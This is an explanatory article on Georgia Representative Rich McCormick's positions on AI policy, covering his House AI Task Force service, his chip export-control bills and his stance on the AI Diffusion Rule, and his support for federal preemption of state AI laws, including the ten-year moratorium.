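# Rich McCormick on artificial intelligence in medicine, defense and federal law

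## McCormick's career and the House AI Task Force, 2023 to 2024

Rich McCormick is a Republican member of the US House of Representatives from Georgia, an emergency physician, and a veteran of the Marine Corps and the Navy. He took office in January 2023. A year later he joined the House AI Task Force, a temporary group of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats that published a report on artificial intelligence (AI) policy in December 2024. Since then he has argued for selling ordinary American AI chips widely abroad, for one set of national AI rules in place of separate state laws, and for using AI to lower the cost of medicine. Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania, another Republican who often speaks on AI, is a different person.

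### From the Marines to the House

McCormick flew helicopters for the Marines before he became a doctor. Ballotpedia's *Rich McCormick* also lists work as a Marine officer instructor at Georgia Tech and Morehouse College, a business degree from National University and a medical degree from Morehouse School of Medicine. Dark, Schneid and Stanton (2024), in *Meet the Emergency Physicians Running for Congress*, add that he trained in emergency medicine through Emory University, at Grady Hospital in Atlanta. He worked as a Navy doctor at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina, where, according to his campaign, he headed a committee on patients taking several drugs at once. He then worked in emergency rooms at Gwinnett Medical Center, in the suburbs northeast of Atlanta, and at Northside Hospital.

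McCormick first ran for Congress in 2020, when he lost Georgia's 7th district to the Democrat Carolyn Bourdeaux by about 10,300 votes out of 371,000. Two years later he won the 6th district with 62% of the vote. In 2024, after Georgia redrew its map, he won a new 7th district with 65%. Task Force documents therefore list him under the 6th district, while documents since January 2025 list him under the 7th.

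McCormick won again in November 2026, beating Tony Kozycki, an immigration attorney from Alpharetta who had never held office, FOX 5 Atlanta's *MAP* (2026) reported the morning after the vote. AJC's *U.S. House District 7* (2026) called the district, which runs from Atlanta's northern suburbs to the mountains around Dahlonega, "solidly Republican" and noted that McCormick had no Republican challenger. Georgia's sitting House members kept their seats, according to 95.5 WSB's *Georgia House races bring familiar faces and new winners to Congress* (2026). McCormick's third term starts in January 2027.

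McCormick is not a technologist and does not claim to be. He spoke on November 3, 2025 at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, which published the transcript as *Congressman Rich McCormick on Securing American AI Leadership* (2025). He described himself as "one of the last guys to get a cell phone" and recalled resisting a computer for as long as he could. Learning about AI, he said, has been "like a PhD course" for him. He thought most lawmakers rely heavily on their staff for such subjects, so a handful of members would end up steering the debate.

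He explains AI by drawing on his medical work. He told the Hudson audience that the technology resembles the brain, where each region controls one function, so a stroke knocks out that function and leaves the rest. This describes current systems only loosely, because language models mostly spread an ability across many parts of the network. But it gives a fair idea of his approach, which is to reason from the bodies and equipment he has worked with as a practitioner.

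### What his committee seats let him do

A House member's influence over AI policy depends a good deal on which groups he belongs to. A committee is a standing body whose subjects are set by House rules. It can call witnesses, demand documents, rewrite a bill line by line (a "markup") and send the result to the full House. A task force is a temporary group that party leaders appoint to study one matter. GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* noted at the task force's launch that it could recommend legislation but would not write any. A caucus is weaker still. Members join voluntarily because they share an interest, and the caucus cannot write or advance bills.

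McCormick's seat on the Armed Services Committee gives him his most direct influence over military AI. The committee drafts the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy and authorizes spending. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members often try to attach bills to it that they cannot pass separately. Capitol Releases' *Richard McCormick*, an archive of his press statements, includes one from June 2026 on his contributions to the act for fiscal year 2027. The committee also covers industrial policy, technology transfer and export controls, according to *Committees and Caucuses*, a page from a committee member's website archived in 2022.

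Export controls are federal rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or require a license for it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee is primarily responsible for export control law in the House. McCormick was speaking at the committee's hearings by January 2024, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 283* (2025) elected him to it for the current Congress on April 1, 2025. He can therefore vote in committee on bills governing which AI chips American companies may sell abroad and to whom.

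McCormick sits on the Science, Space, and Technology Committee and has chaired its oversight subcommittee since February 2025. In the announcement, *Congressman McCormick Appointed Chairman of Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee* (Office of Rich McCormick, 2025), he said he looked forward to working with NASA, the National Science Foundation, the White House science office and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and voluntary guidance for AI. A subcommittee chair picks the hearing topics and most of the witnesses, and McCormick has used this power for AI at least once, in a February 2026 hearing on how to get more data centers built. A chair cannot order an agency to change course, which requires Congress to pass a law or adjust a budget.

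McCormick joined the Oversight and Government Reform Committee, his fourth, on April 1, 2026. The Office of Rich McCormick's *Congressman McCormick Appointed to Serve on The House Oversight Committee* (2026) reports his assignment to its subcommittee for cybersecurity and information technology, which oversees how federal agencies buy and run their computer systems, including AI. That October he introduced the Common-Sense Cloud Security Act, which, according to his office, would direct NIST to write updated security standards for cloud computing.

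McCormick's committee seats largely leave out two of the subjects he talks about most, civilian health care and preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. In 2025 House Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and McCormick defended the idea in public. The text came from the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Route Fifty's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regs aims to level the playing field* (2025). He has no seat on that committee, so he could argue for the moratorium and vote on it on the floor, but he had no part in the markup. Most of civilian health care also belongs to committees he does not sit on, so he has a doctor's authority on medical AI but fairly little procedural power over it.

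### The House AI Task Force

Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries announced the Task Force on February 20, 2024. Congress had by then spent a year on AI, but Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024) reported that a string of high-level forums and proposals had led to no legislation. The two leaders asked for a report with guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals. They wanted to know how the country could keep its lead in AI and which "guardrails" might protect it from present and future threats.

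Each leader appointed twelve members from the relevant committees. The even split was unusual, since the majority party nearly always takes more seats on ordinary House committees. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired the group, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. Lieu called himself a "recovering Computer Science major" in the announcement from the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024). The members ranged from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the left to Michael Cloud and Eric Burlison on the right, so anything they could all sign was likely to be moderate in tone and contain few specifics.

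The task force spent ten months talking to experts, doing research and consulting the permanent committees, which would have to turn any recommendation into law. Its report, published on December 17, 2024, runs to 253 pages, or 273 with the front matter. It contains 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). There are chapters on preemption, national security and health care, all subjects McCormick has returned to.

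Seven principles guide the whole document. Lawmakers should:

- ask whether a given problem is really new with AI or whether existing law already covers it;
- promote innovation;
- protect people against AI's risks and harms;
- equip the government to use AI itself;
- leave regulation to the agencies that already oversee each sector;
- move in increments;
- keep humans at the center of policy.

The fifth and sixth principles, sectoral regulation and incrementalism, matter most. Under a sectoral approach, the Food and Drug Administration would handle AI in medical devices and bank regulators would handle AI in lending, with no new agency in charge of AI as a whole. Incrementalism means passing narrow laws as the technology becomes clearer and putting off a comprehensive act. When the report came out, Lieu explained this caution by saying that hardware and software were changing so fast that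 "we don't know what we don't know," and he called the report "only the first step" (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024).

The Task Force published its report at a poor time for follow-up. Republicans were about to take full control of Congress and the White House, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) noted. The Task Force ended with the old Congress on January 3, 2025, less than three weeks after publishing. By the time Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi published *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* in February 2025, no body in the House was responsible for carrying out the recommendations.

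McCormick's individual contribution is hard to determine. The membership lists of February and December 2024 both name him last among the Republicans. The two press releases quote Johnson, Jeffries, Obernolte and Lieu, but none of the other 22 members, and neither release connects McCormick with a particular chapter, finding or recommendation. He seems to deserve a share of the credit for a consensus document, but not personal credit for any one of its 89 recommendations.

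McCormick's own recollection of the Task Force is brief. At Hudson he complained that it had dealt with people who worried more about where research took place than about what it would achieve. He did not name them or make clear whether they were colleagues or witnesses. He also said he was "almost positive" that he was the only person "on both AI task force and cybersecurity," but he did not say which cybersecurity body he meant, so the claim is hard to check.

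Jason Hsu, the Hudson fellow who hosted the event, asked whether the United States should write a national AI strategy, as China was doing. McCormick asked in reply whether anybody in the room had read the Task Force's report, then answered himself, "Nope." He said the members had put a lot of time and effort into it and had come up with plenty of strategy, which was now "being sidetracked." The machine-made transcript garbles this remark, but its general meaning is clear enough. McCormick did not say who or what was sidetracking the strategy, and moved on to the danger of China cutting off American supplies.

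The complaint that the report went unread rests on an anecdote about one audience, though a telling one, since these people had come to hear about AI policy. The complaint about the strategy is hard to test, because the 89 recommendations are addressed to many different committees and no single bill's passage or defeat would settle the matter. House leaders had also made the task force easy to set aside by giving it an expiry date and no power to draft legislation. LegiPlex's *Richard McCormick Authored & Sponsored Legislation* shows that McCormick did co-sponsor at least one bill in the spirit of the report, the CREATE AI Act of March 2025, which would give researchers shared access to computing power and data.

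### Did he co-chair the AI Caucus?

McCormick almost certainly did not co-chair the Congressional AI Caucus in 2025, despite a claim that he did. The caucus is separate from the Task Force and older. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*, Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, and John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, founded it during the 2017–2018 Congress to keep members informed about the technology. It brings in experts from universities, government and business to do this.

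The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus lists Democrats Don Beyer and Doris Matsui and Republicans Michael McCaul and Jay Obernolte as its four chairs on its own page. The official register of caucus officers, in the Committee on House Administration Democrats' *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2025), lists the same four as of December 9, 2025.

Descriptions of McCormick from that year make it unlikely that he held the caucus post earlier in the year and gave it up, though the register, which shows only one moment, cannot rule this out. Route Fifty identified him in May 2025 as a former Task Force member. Hudson's notice for the November event, which was entirely about AI, listed McCormick's committees, subcommittee chairmanship and Task Force service but no caucus post, which would have been an obvious addition. The Federation of American Scientists' profile,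 *Rep. McCormick (R-GA)*, does not mention one either. His office does publicize caucus work. In April 2026 it announced that he and the Maryland Democrat Glenn Ivey were launching a Sickle Cell Disease Caucus.

No published source for the claim has been found. A mix-up is the most likely origin, though this is a guess. The Task Force and the caucus are easy to confuse because Obernolte chaired the first and co-chairs the second, and Beyer belonged to both. McCaul's similar surname may have added to the confusion. It is also unclear whether McCormick is an ordinary member of the caucus, because the House register covers only officers and each caucus keeps its own membership list.

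## Chip exports and competition with China, 2023 to 2026

McCormick began his work on chips by trying to tighten export controls. In 2022 the Commerce Department had stopped American companies from selling China the advanced chips used to build AI. The controls covered sales of the chips but not remote access to them, so a Chinese company could rent time on the same hardware from a cloud provider and train a model in a data center abroad. In July 2023 the Office of Rep. Rich McCormick (2023) announced a bill to close this gap and said China was already using it to get around the ban.

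### Renting what China cannot buy

The CLOUD AI Act, short for Closing Loopholes for the Overseas Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence, would have barred Americans and American companies from supporting remote use of the restricted chips by entities in China or Macau. McCormick's office said he had "co-authored" it. Democrat Jeff Jackson of North Carolina introduced the bill with McCormick, Republican Mike Lawler of New York and Democrat Jasmine Crockett of Texas (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023). It went to the Foreign Affairs Committee and no further, according to Congress Docket's *Closing Loopholes for the Overseas Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

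Even if the measure had passed, a Chinese firm could probably have rented chips from a data center with no American owner. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a data center contractor's account of later legislation, reports that the Chinese company INF Tech rented access to 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia.

The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reported that the same four members later introduced a broader bill, the Remote Access Security Act. It lapsed when that Congress ended, and Lawler reintroduced it in 2025. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) lists McCormick among the original cosponsors. The bill would extend export controls to foreign persons who use controlled chips remotely over a network. Crowell & Moring (2026) noted that this would be a large change for cloud companies, which have operated for nearly twenty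 years on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export.

The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to eeNews Europe. McCormick, an original cosponsor, very probably voted yes, though the total does not show individual votes. The bill's Senate backers include a different McCormick, Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania.

The bill was still pending in the Senate in June 2026. On November 16 the Commerce Department acted without it, issuing a rule to block Chinese AI companies and other restricted entities from remotely using America's advanced AI chips, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). McCormick and his co-sponsors had spotted this gap more than three years earlier, with the CLOUD AI Act.

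### The AI Diffusion Rule

McCormick's best-known position on chips contrasts with this. On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. The United States and 18 close allies could buy them almost freely, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. The rule capped each remaining country, in Tier Two, at roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, though approved companies could get more. Companies had to comply from May 15.

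On April 30 McCormick and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw or restructure the rule. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Rich McCormick (2025), focuses on Tier Two, which held more than 150 countries, including some NATO allies and European Union members. They argued that buyers there would turn to America's competitors and China would fill the gap, as they said had already happened with 5G mobile networks. They also argued that American chipmakers would lose the foreign revenue that pays for their next generation of chips.

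McCormick and Franklin objected in the letter that the rule limited sales "regardless of cluster size." That overstates its reach, because the rule exempted orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips, enough for a university or a hospital. A larger problem is that they did not say what should replace the caps. They shared the goal of keeping chips from reaching China through other countries and offered to help write "a more targeted" approach, but did not describe it. Indonesia, where INF Tech rented its Blackwells, was a Tier Two country, so the caps McCormick opposed would have limited the offshore capacity that he tried to close to Chinese customers through his own bills.

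Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that some senators wanted to preserve the rule's security requirements for overseas data centers after its repeal. Lutnick said in late July that the administration was still working on a replacement.

### Credit for the repeal

The Commerce Department announced in early May 2025, about a week after McCormick's letter, that it would scrap the rule. In a May 12 Washington Examiner op-ed, *Don't let AI slip away* (2025), McCormick wrote that he had "led the charge" to change it. At the Hudson Institute that November, he said that his letter had "made all the difference in the world" and that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had not settled the matter. Moments later he called the repeal "a group effort" and credited President Trump, with advice from Huang and other executives.

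The second version fits the record much better. Nvidia had publicly attacked the rule the day it came out. Seven Republican senators wrote to Lutnick on April 11 urging him to withdraw it, as Freifeld reported for Reuters, and the Office of Sen. Roger Wicker published the text in *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The industry group TechNet also sent Lutnick a letter. Reuters reported on April 29, a day before McCormick wrote, that officials were already thinking of abandoning the tiers. McCormick's letter may have helped, but he joined a campaign that was close to winning.

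### The industry-standard argument

McCormick wants American chips to be the "industry standard," a phrase he used repeatedly at Hudson. He argued that people stay with the technology they know, such as a Galaxy or an iPhone, and that a worse product can win if it is cheap and widely available. He compared the danger to what happened to Betamax, the video format that lost to VHS.

McCormick's premise holds up fairly well, although phones and video recorders are loose analogies for data centers, whose owners compare price and performance closely. The reason, which he did not give, is that most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's own software, and must rewrite and retest them to use another company's chips. A country that builds its first large data centers on Huawei's chips would face the same work if it later switched away from them.

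McCormick also assumes that if American companies don't sell AI chips abroad, Chinese companies will. That assumption was weak in 2025 because China had few AI chips to export. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that June that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to customers inside China. The comparison with 5G fails on this point because Huawei had plenty of network equipment to export. The assumption should become stronger as Chinese output grows, so McCormick may later be right about a danger that was mostly hypothetical when he described it.

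From this he concludes that the United States should sell its "basic" chips widely and protect only the technology that matters most for weapons and cybersecurity. He never said how to distinguish the two. At Hudson he complained that the Diffusion Rule had stopped companies from selling "just our basic chips," but in his own letter he described the rule as covering chips above a performance threshold, for use in AI data centers. Developers use those chips to train large models.

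Less powerful chips can also be used in weapons. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* cites reports from August 2026 that Ukrainian investigators had found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer module, in a new Russian cruise missile and in drones that chose when to strike without a human operator. Nvidia said it did not sell the Jetson line in Russia but that resellers did.

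McCormick also thinks Americans worry too much about copying. Citing Elon Musk's attitude to patents and the book *Chip War*, he argued that the Soviet Union fell behind in microchips once it settled for imitating American ones. That is a reasonable lesson about imitation, but the main purpose of the export controls is to stop China from using the chips, and a lab can train a powerful model on Nvidia chips without learning how to make them.

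McCormick would still sort countries by trust. He told the Hudson audience that information should flow very freely to a "special few," naming Japan, Great Britain and Australia, and that the most sensitive technology might need protection even from some close allies. So he disagrees with the Diffusion Rule mostly about how much middle-tier countries may buy.

### How short of computing power are Chinese labs?

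Supporters of tighter controls say that what Chinese labs lack most is computing power. The labs already have strong researchers, money and electricity, they argue, and every chip sold or rented to them eases the shortage.

Chinese developers have supplied some of the best evidence for this. In its December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less computing power for training than the leading American labs. The following month, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, sent Republicans on the Foreign Affairs Committee a fact sheet citing a Chinese admission that the country cannot beat the United States in AI without better chips, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Chinese firms also rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia, which they would be unlikely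 to do if chips at home served them as well.

McCormick's side replies that a shortage now may produce a stronger rival later. Huang argued that blocking Nvidia would give the Chinese market to local products that can already do much of what Nvidia's chips do. By 2026 the Trump administration had adopted a version of this view. As Lawfare described the policy, the administration preferred selling chips to China, with a 25% tariff on the sales, to leaving the market to Chinese makers. Jason Hsu, the Hudson host, asked McCormick whether America should get China "hooked" on its technology. McCormick answered mostly about sales to the rest of the world, but warned that China would come to dominate if it did not rely on American technology at all.

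Both sides could be right, because the same shortage can slow Chinese labs this year and send more customers to Huawei. But the dependence argument works only if Beijing accepts being dependent. Hsu mentioned in his question that Washington had already agreed to let Nvidia sell China a weaker chip and that China "didn't take the bait." If China means to build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, the United States would give up its short-term advantage and gain little by selling to it. McCormick's argument works better for Southeast Asia or the Gulf than for China.

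### His bills and votes since 2025

McCormick introduced H.R. 1486, the Economic Espionage Prevention Act, in February 2025. It would let the president sanction companies from foreign adversary countries that knowingly steal trade secrets, violate US export controls or give material support to an adversary's military. The president could freeze the companies' American property and deny visas to the people involved, and could waive the sanctions for 180 days at a time. The bill would also require a State Department report on Chinese supplies to Russia's arms industry, according to its text in the Congressional Record, *Economic Espionage Prevention Act* (2025).

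In the House debate on the Economic Espionage Prevention Act on May 5, 2025, McCormick said that semiconductors from China were critical to Russian targeting and command. Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, spoke in favor of the bill and thanked McCormick for negotiating changes. WorldECR (2025) reported that the House passed it by voice vote and sent it to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The bill had not moved by June 2026, according to Congress Docket (2025), and it will expire on January 3, 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

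At Hudson, McCormick criticized a chip measure from his friend Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, as "basically the Diffusion Act 2.0." He almost certainly meant the GAIN AI Act, which would restrict exports of advanced AI chips to countries under an arms embargo so that American buyers come first. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) dates the bill to November 2025, though the Senate had already put a version in its defense bill in October. Nvidia had compared the measure to the Diffusion Rule in September. The comparison is poor because the Diffusion Rule limited sales to more than 150 mostly friendly countries, while Banks's bill targets China and a few other embargoed states.

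McCormick's clearest vote came on January 21, 2026, when the Foreign Affairs Committee took up the AI Overwatch Act. Roll Call (2026) reported that the bill, by committee chairman Brian Mast of Florida, would require a license to export certain AI chips and let Congress block sales to adversaries. It would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for two years. Mast asked why Congress would not want to know "what the AI arms dealers want to sell to our adversaries." White House AI adviser David Sacks opposed the bill, and critics on the right said it undercut Trump's authority.

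The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2, with McCormick and Andy Barr of Kentucky voting no. Axios gave no reason for either vote, and McCormick may have objected to the power the bill gave Congress rather than to its ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. Still, his vote is hard to reconcile with his promise at Hudson that wide sales would not mean giving away "our best stuff," because Blackwell was then Nvidia's leading product line. According to the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), the bill would also tie allies and partners to American AI systems, which McCormick wants.

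Three months later the committee approved 22 bills in one session, most of them on export controls. McCormick's H.R. 7962, on reviewing how federal departments settle disputes under the export control law, passed 44 to 0, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Nobody voted against higher civil penalties or a ten-year window for prosecuting violations either. A bill to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment passed 36 to 8, and one to promote American AI exports passed 37 to 7. The summary gives only totals, so McCormick's votes on those two are unclear.

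Politics turned sharply against Nvidia in November 2026. Huang resigned after admitting to an affair. In *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, Mollenkamp (2026) wrote that reports identified the woman as an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, and that the US government believes she spied for China. Mollenkamp does not mention McCormick, who had twice cited conversations with Huang when arguing for exports. A week later, Mast published details of Nvidia's and AMD's license applications for China in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026).

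Senators have proposed amending the NDAA to ban exports of very powerful chips to countries of concern and to require security features that would show when someone has diverted a chip. Talking Points Memo reported that by November 24 many Republicans were signaling that a bill with tighter controls was coming, possibly with enough votes to override a veto. McCormick's committee seats will make it hard for him to stay out of the debate.

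### Taiwan, talent and energy

McCormick's dislike of isolation also shapes his other views on the competition. He wants the United States to share more advanced military technology with Taiwan, which makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips. He said those weapons would help protect TSMC, Taiwan's main chipmaker, and that Americans are "looking at this backwards" when they fear that China would get the technology. McCormick, a Marine who knows amphibious warfare, wants to make the island a "porcupine," so well defended that invading it would not be worth the losses. He also said that recognizing Taiwan as a nation would be a good step, though doing so would break with decades of American policy.

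He told the Hudson audience that China has 47% of all AI developers and about 50% of all AI patents, but gave no source for either figure. The first matches an estimate in the think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker*, but that estimate is the share of top AI researchers in 2022 who had earned their first degree in China. Only 28% of top AI researchers worked in China, compared with 42% in the United States. The patent figure is, if anything, too low. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* credited China with about 70% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2023, though the number of patents is a poor measure of their quality.

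The correct talent figure supports McCormick's argument better than the one he gave, because it shows how many Chinese-trained researchers choose to work outside China. He wants immigration "right-sized" to each industry's needs and regrets that so many foreign students go home to compete with Americans. He also said that young Americans were struggling to find entry-level technology jobs, so he does not favor unlimited hiring from abroad. When Hsu brought up the new $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire foreign workers, McCormick did not say whether he supported it.

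He expects electricity to seriously limit American AI and puts most of his hope in nuclear power. In his most unusual proposal, he suggested that the Navy could remove the weapons and classified equipment from its retired nuclear ships, tie the ships up at a pier and connect them to the grid. They would have cooling water, a site that is easy to guard and engineers who already know the reactors. He did not discuss the practical problems. Nuclear ships often retire when their fuel is nearly spent, and much of their machinery turns propellers and cannot generate electricity without a costly conversion.

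## State AI laws and a federal standard, 2025 to 2026

McCormick wants Congress, not the states, to write the rules for AI, largely because he thinks conflicting state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. In February 2025 he apparently urged his own state not to act. Brandon Beach, the Republican chairman of the Georgia Senate's economic development committee, said at a hearing that McCormick had phoned to ask "us not to do anything on AI," the Georgia Recorder reported. The committee did not vote on the AI bill it was considering.

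### The Georgia bill

The bill was the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 37*, the AI Accountability Act, by John Albers, a Republican from Roswell. It would have required every state agency, county, city and school system to publish a plan by the end of 2026 for its own use of AI. Each plan would have had to cover the AI's purpose, how the agency would avoid bias and protect personal data, the role of humans in overseeing the system, and what would happen if it failed. A 12-member advisory board would have written model plans and made recommendations every year. The bill contained no rules for private companies.

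Albers told the Recorder that McCormick was "clearly mistaken and not familiar with this bill," since it dealt only with state and local government. Josh McLaurin, a Democrat on the committee, agreed, saying Congress would never set up a body to advise Georgia's local governments. Albers also doubted Congress would pass anything on AI. McCormick's office did not respond to the paper's request for comment, so Beach's account of the call is the only one.

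Albers had the stronger argument. A county that publishes a plan for its own AI does not stop a developer from selling software in other states. At most, the county would ask the developer some extra questions.

The call's effect is less clear. Beach denied that he was blocking the bill because of McCormick, and he and another Republican, Frank Ginn, separately objected to creating a new board when the Senate had just passed a bill to cut red tape. Beach promised Albers another hearing, but the Georgia State Senate's *2026 Composite Status* (2026) records no action on the bill after it went to committee in January 2025, and the legislation tracker Ungovr lists it as dead.

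Beach's committee also received Senate Bill 167 that February, which covered private companies that use certain AI systems. It went no further either. McCormick's argument fits that bill much better, so he may have had it in mind when he called, though this is a guess. At the Hudson Institute in November, he said that Georgia had "just staved off state regulation," but he did not name a bill.

### The ten-year moratorium

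The state AI moratorium would have applied McCormick's request nationwide by stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Route Fifty reported that Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought it was aimed at laws like Colorado's. Colorado's law, passed in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. As passed, it required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It also required companies to notify people when AI played a part in such a decision. The law had not taken effect by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Under the moratorium, Colorado could have kept the law but not enforced it.

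Zweifel-Keegan was less sure how the moratorium would affect the dozens of state laws on a state's own use of AI. Georgia's Senate Bill 37 was that kind of measure, so McCormick had apparently asked Georgia to drop a bill that might have survived the moratorium.

McCormick defended the moratorium on May 21, 2025, at an event held by the publisher GovExec. He said a company that develops something good in one state and then tries to sell it in others is "going to die in regulations." He called this "regulatory purgatory" and said he wanted small developers to have the same chance as everyone else to turn "mom-and-pop shops into billion-dollar industries." Hours later, the House passed the budget bill containing the moratorium 215 to 214, with McCormick voting in favor.

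He has a point about small developers, since a firm with five employees can't pay lawyers to follow fifty laws the way a large company can. Colorado excused some businesses with fewer than 50 employees from several duties, but only businesses that use AI systems, not those that develop and sell them. Still, the moratorium would have reached well beyond laws that burden small firms. Later in 2025, California and New York passed safety laws for developers of the most powerful models. Blocking those laws would have helped a handful of very large companies and done almost nothing for small developers.

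More than 140 consumer protection groups asked House leaders to reject the moratorium. They wrote that harms from AI systems were "already well-documented" and that states were acting to reduce them. They said many state laws were meant to prevent discrimination by algorithms and give people some recourse when an automated system hurts them.

McCormick objected to rules that differ from state to state, while the groups objected to having no rules. Federal rules could have addressed both objections, but the moratorium did not include any. It would have suspended the state laws immediately without setting a deadline for Congress to replace them. McCormick was optimistic that federal rules would follow, but Albers, who had watched Congress for a long time, was not.

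McCormick's position also went further than the House AI Task Force's report of December 2024. The Task Force described preemption as one tool Congress could use and warned that it raises difficult legal and policy questions. Congress could set a floor, which lets states pass stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. The Task Force recommended a study of the rules that already apply to AI in each sector, but did not recommend a floor or a ceiling. Five months later, before Congress had done that study, McCormick was defending a ten-year halt to state enforcement.

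The moratorium failed in the Senate. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money, because this type of budget bill can contain only fiscal measures. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him, then withdrew her support and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate agreed, 99 to 1 (*Technology states fight Trump's AI push*, 2025). Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, called the July 1 vote a clear rejection of the moratorium but saw lasting pressure to centralize authority over AI.

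McCormick did not accept the defeat as final. Route Fifty's *Congress' AI moratorium isn't dead yet, Rep. McCormick says* (2025) quoted him that July addressing the argument that states should have the right to regulate AI independently. He was right that the idea would return. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) describes how, by November, House Republican leaders were considering putting preemption into the NDAA. The final defense law left it out.

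He did not, however, cosponsor the separate House bill for a five-year moratorium, which Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced in September 2025. LegisLetter's *H.R. 5388* (2026) listed no cosponsors in April 2026, so McCormick's absence probably reflects the bill's prospects more than his views.

### "50 states doing it 50 different ways"

At Hudson in November 2025, McCormick contrasted China, where one man makes the decisions, with the United States, where people can compare "50 states doing it 50 different ways," see who does it better and copy them. He added that "it doesn't matter if it's AI or energy or whatever it is." Yet in the same talk he warned against states "overregulating" and disrupting interstate commerce. His argument for comparing states seems to undercut his overall position, because nobody can compare 50 AI policies if Congress stops the states from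 enforcing any.

The best way to reconcile the two is to ask whom a state's decision affects. If Georgia makes a bad decision about its own schools or power plants, it mostly affects Georgians. But a Georgia developer who sells an AI product in Colorado has to follow Colorado's law, and may design the whole product to meet the strictest state's rules to avoid making two versions. So McCormick could consistently want states to compete over their own affairs while Congress sets the rules for products that cross state lines. McCormick had also just been praising the hundreds or thousands of American companies working on AI, so he may have been thinking more about competition between businesses than between legislatures.

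This gives him a principled reason to oppose some of Colorado's duties on developers, but it doesn't explain the moratorium's full breadth, since a state law on how local landlords or employers use AI affects mostly that state's own residents. It is also inconsistent with his reported call about Georgia, because Senate Bill 37 concerned Georgia's own agencies, and other states could have watched the results before deciding whether to copy it.

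A second argument in the Hudson talk explains his record better. McCormick objects to heavy regulation in general. He warned against "state laws or federal laws" that make American companies less competitive. As an example, he said that repaving less than a mile of road in his district had cost three quarters of a million dollars and taken an extra 18 months because of regulation. He did not want the same to happen to AI.

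McCormick's main cautionary example was Europe, which he said was regulating itself "into oblivion." Europe is an awkward example for someone who wants a single rulebook, because the European Union's AI Act already applies across all 27 member countries so that companies don't face 27 national laws. If the act is hurting European companies, as McCormick believes, the problem is what it requires of them, and a US federal law could require the same things. A uniform standard therefore gives him what he wants only if its requirements are also light.

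### Trump's order and Georgia's response

In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In December he signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump wants states to back down on AI laws* (2025). States with laws on the list could lose federal money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration was relying on lawsuits and financial pressure.

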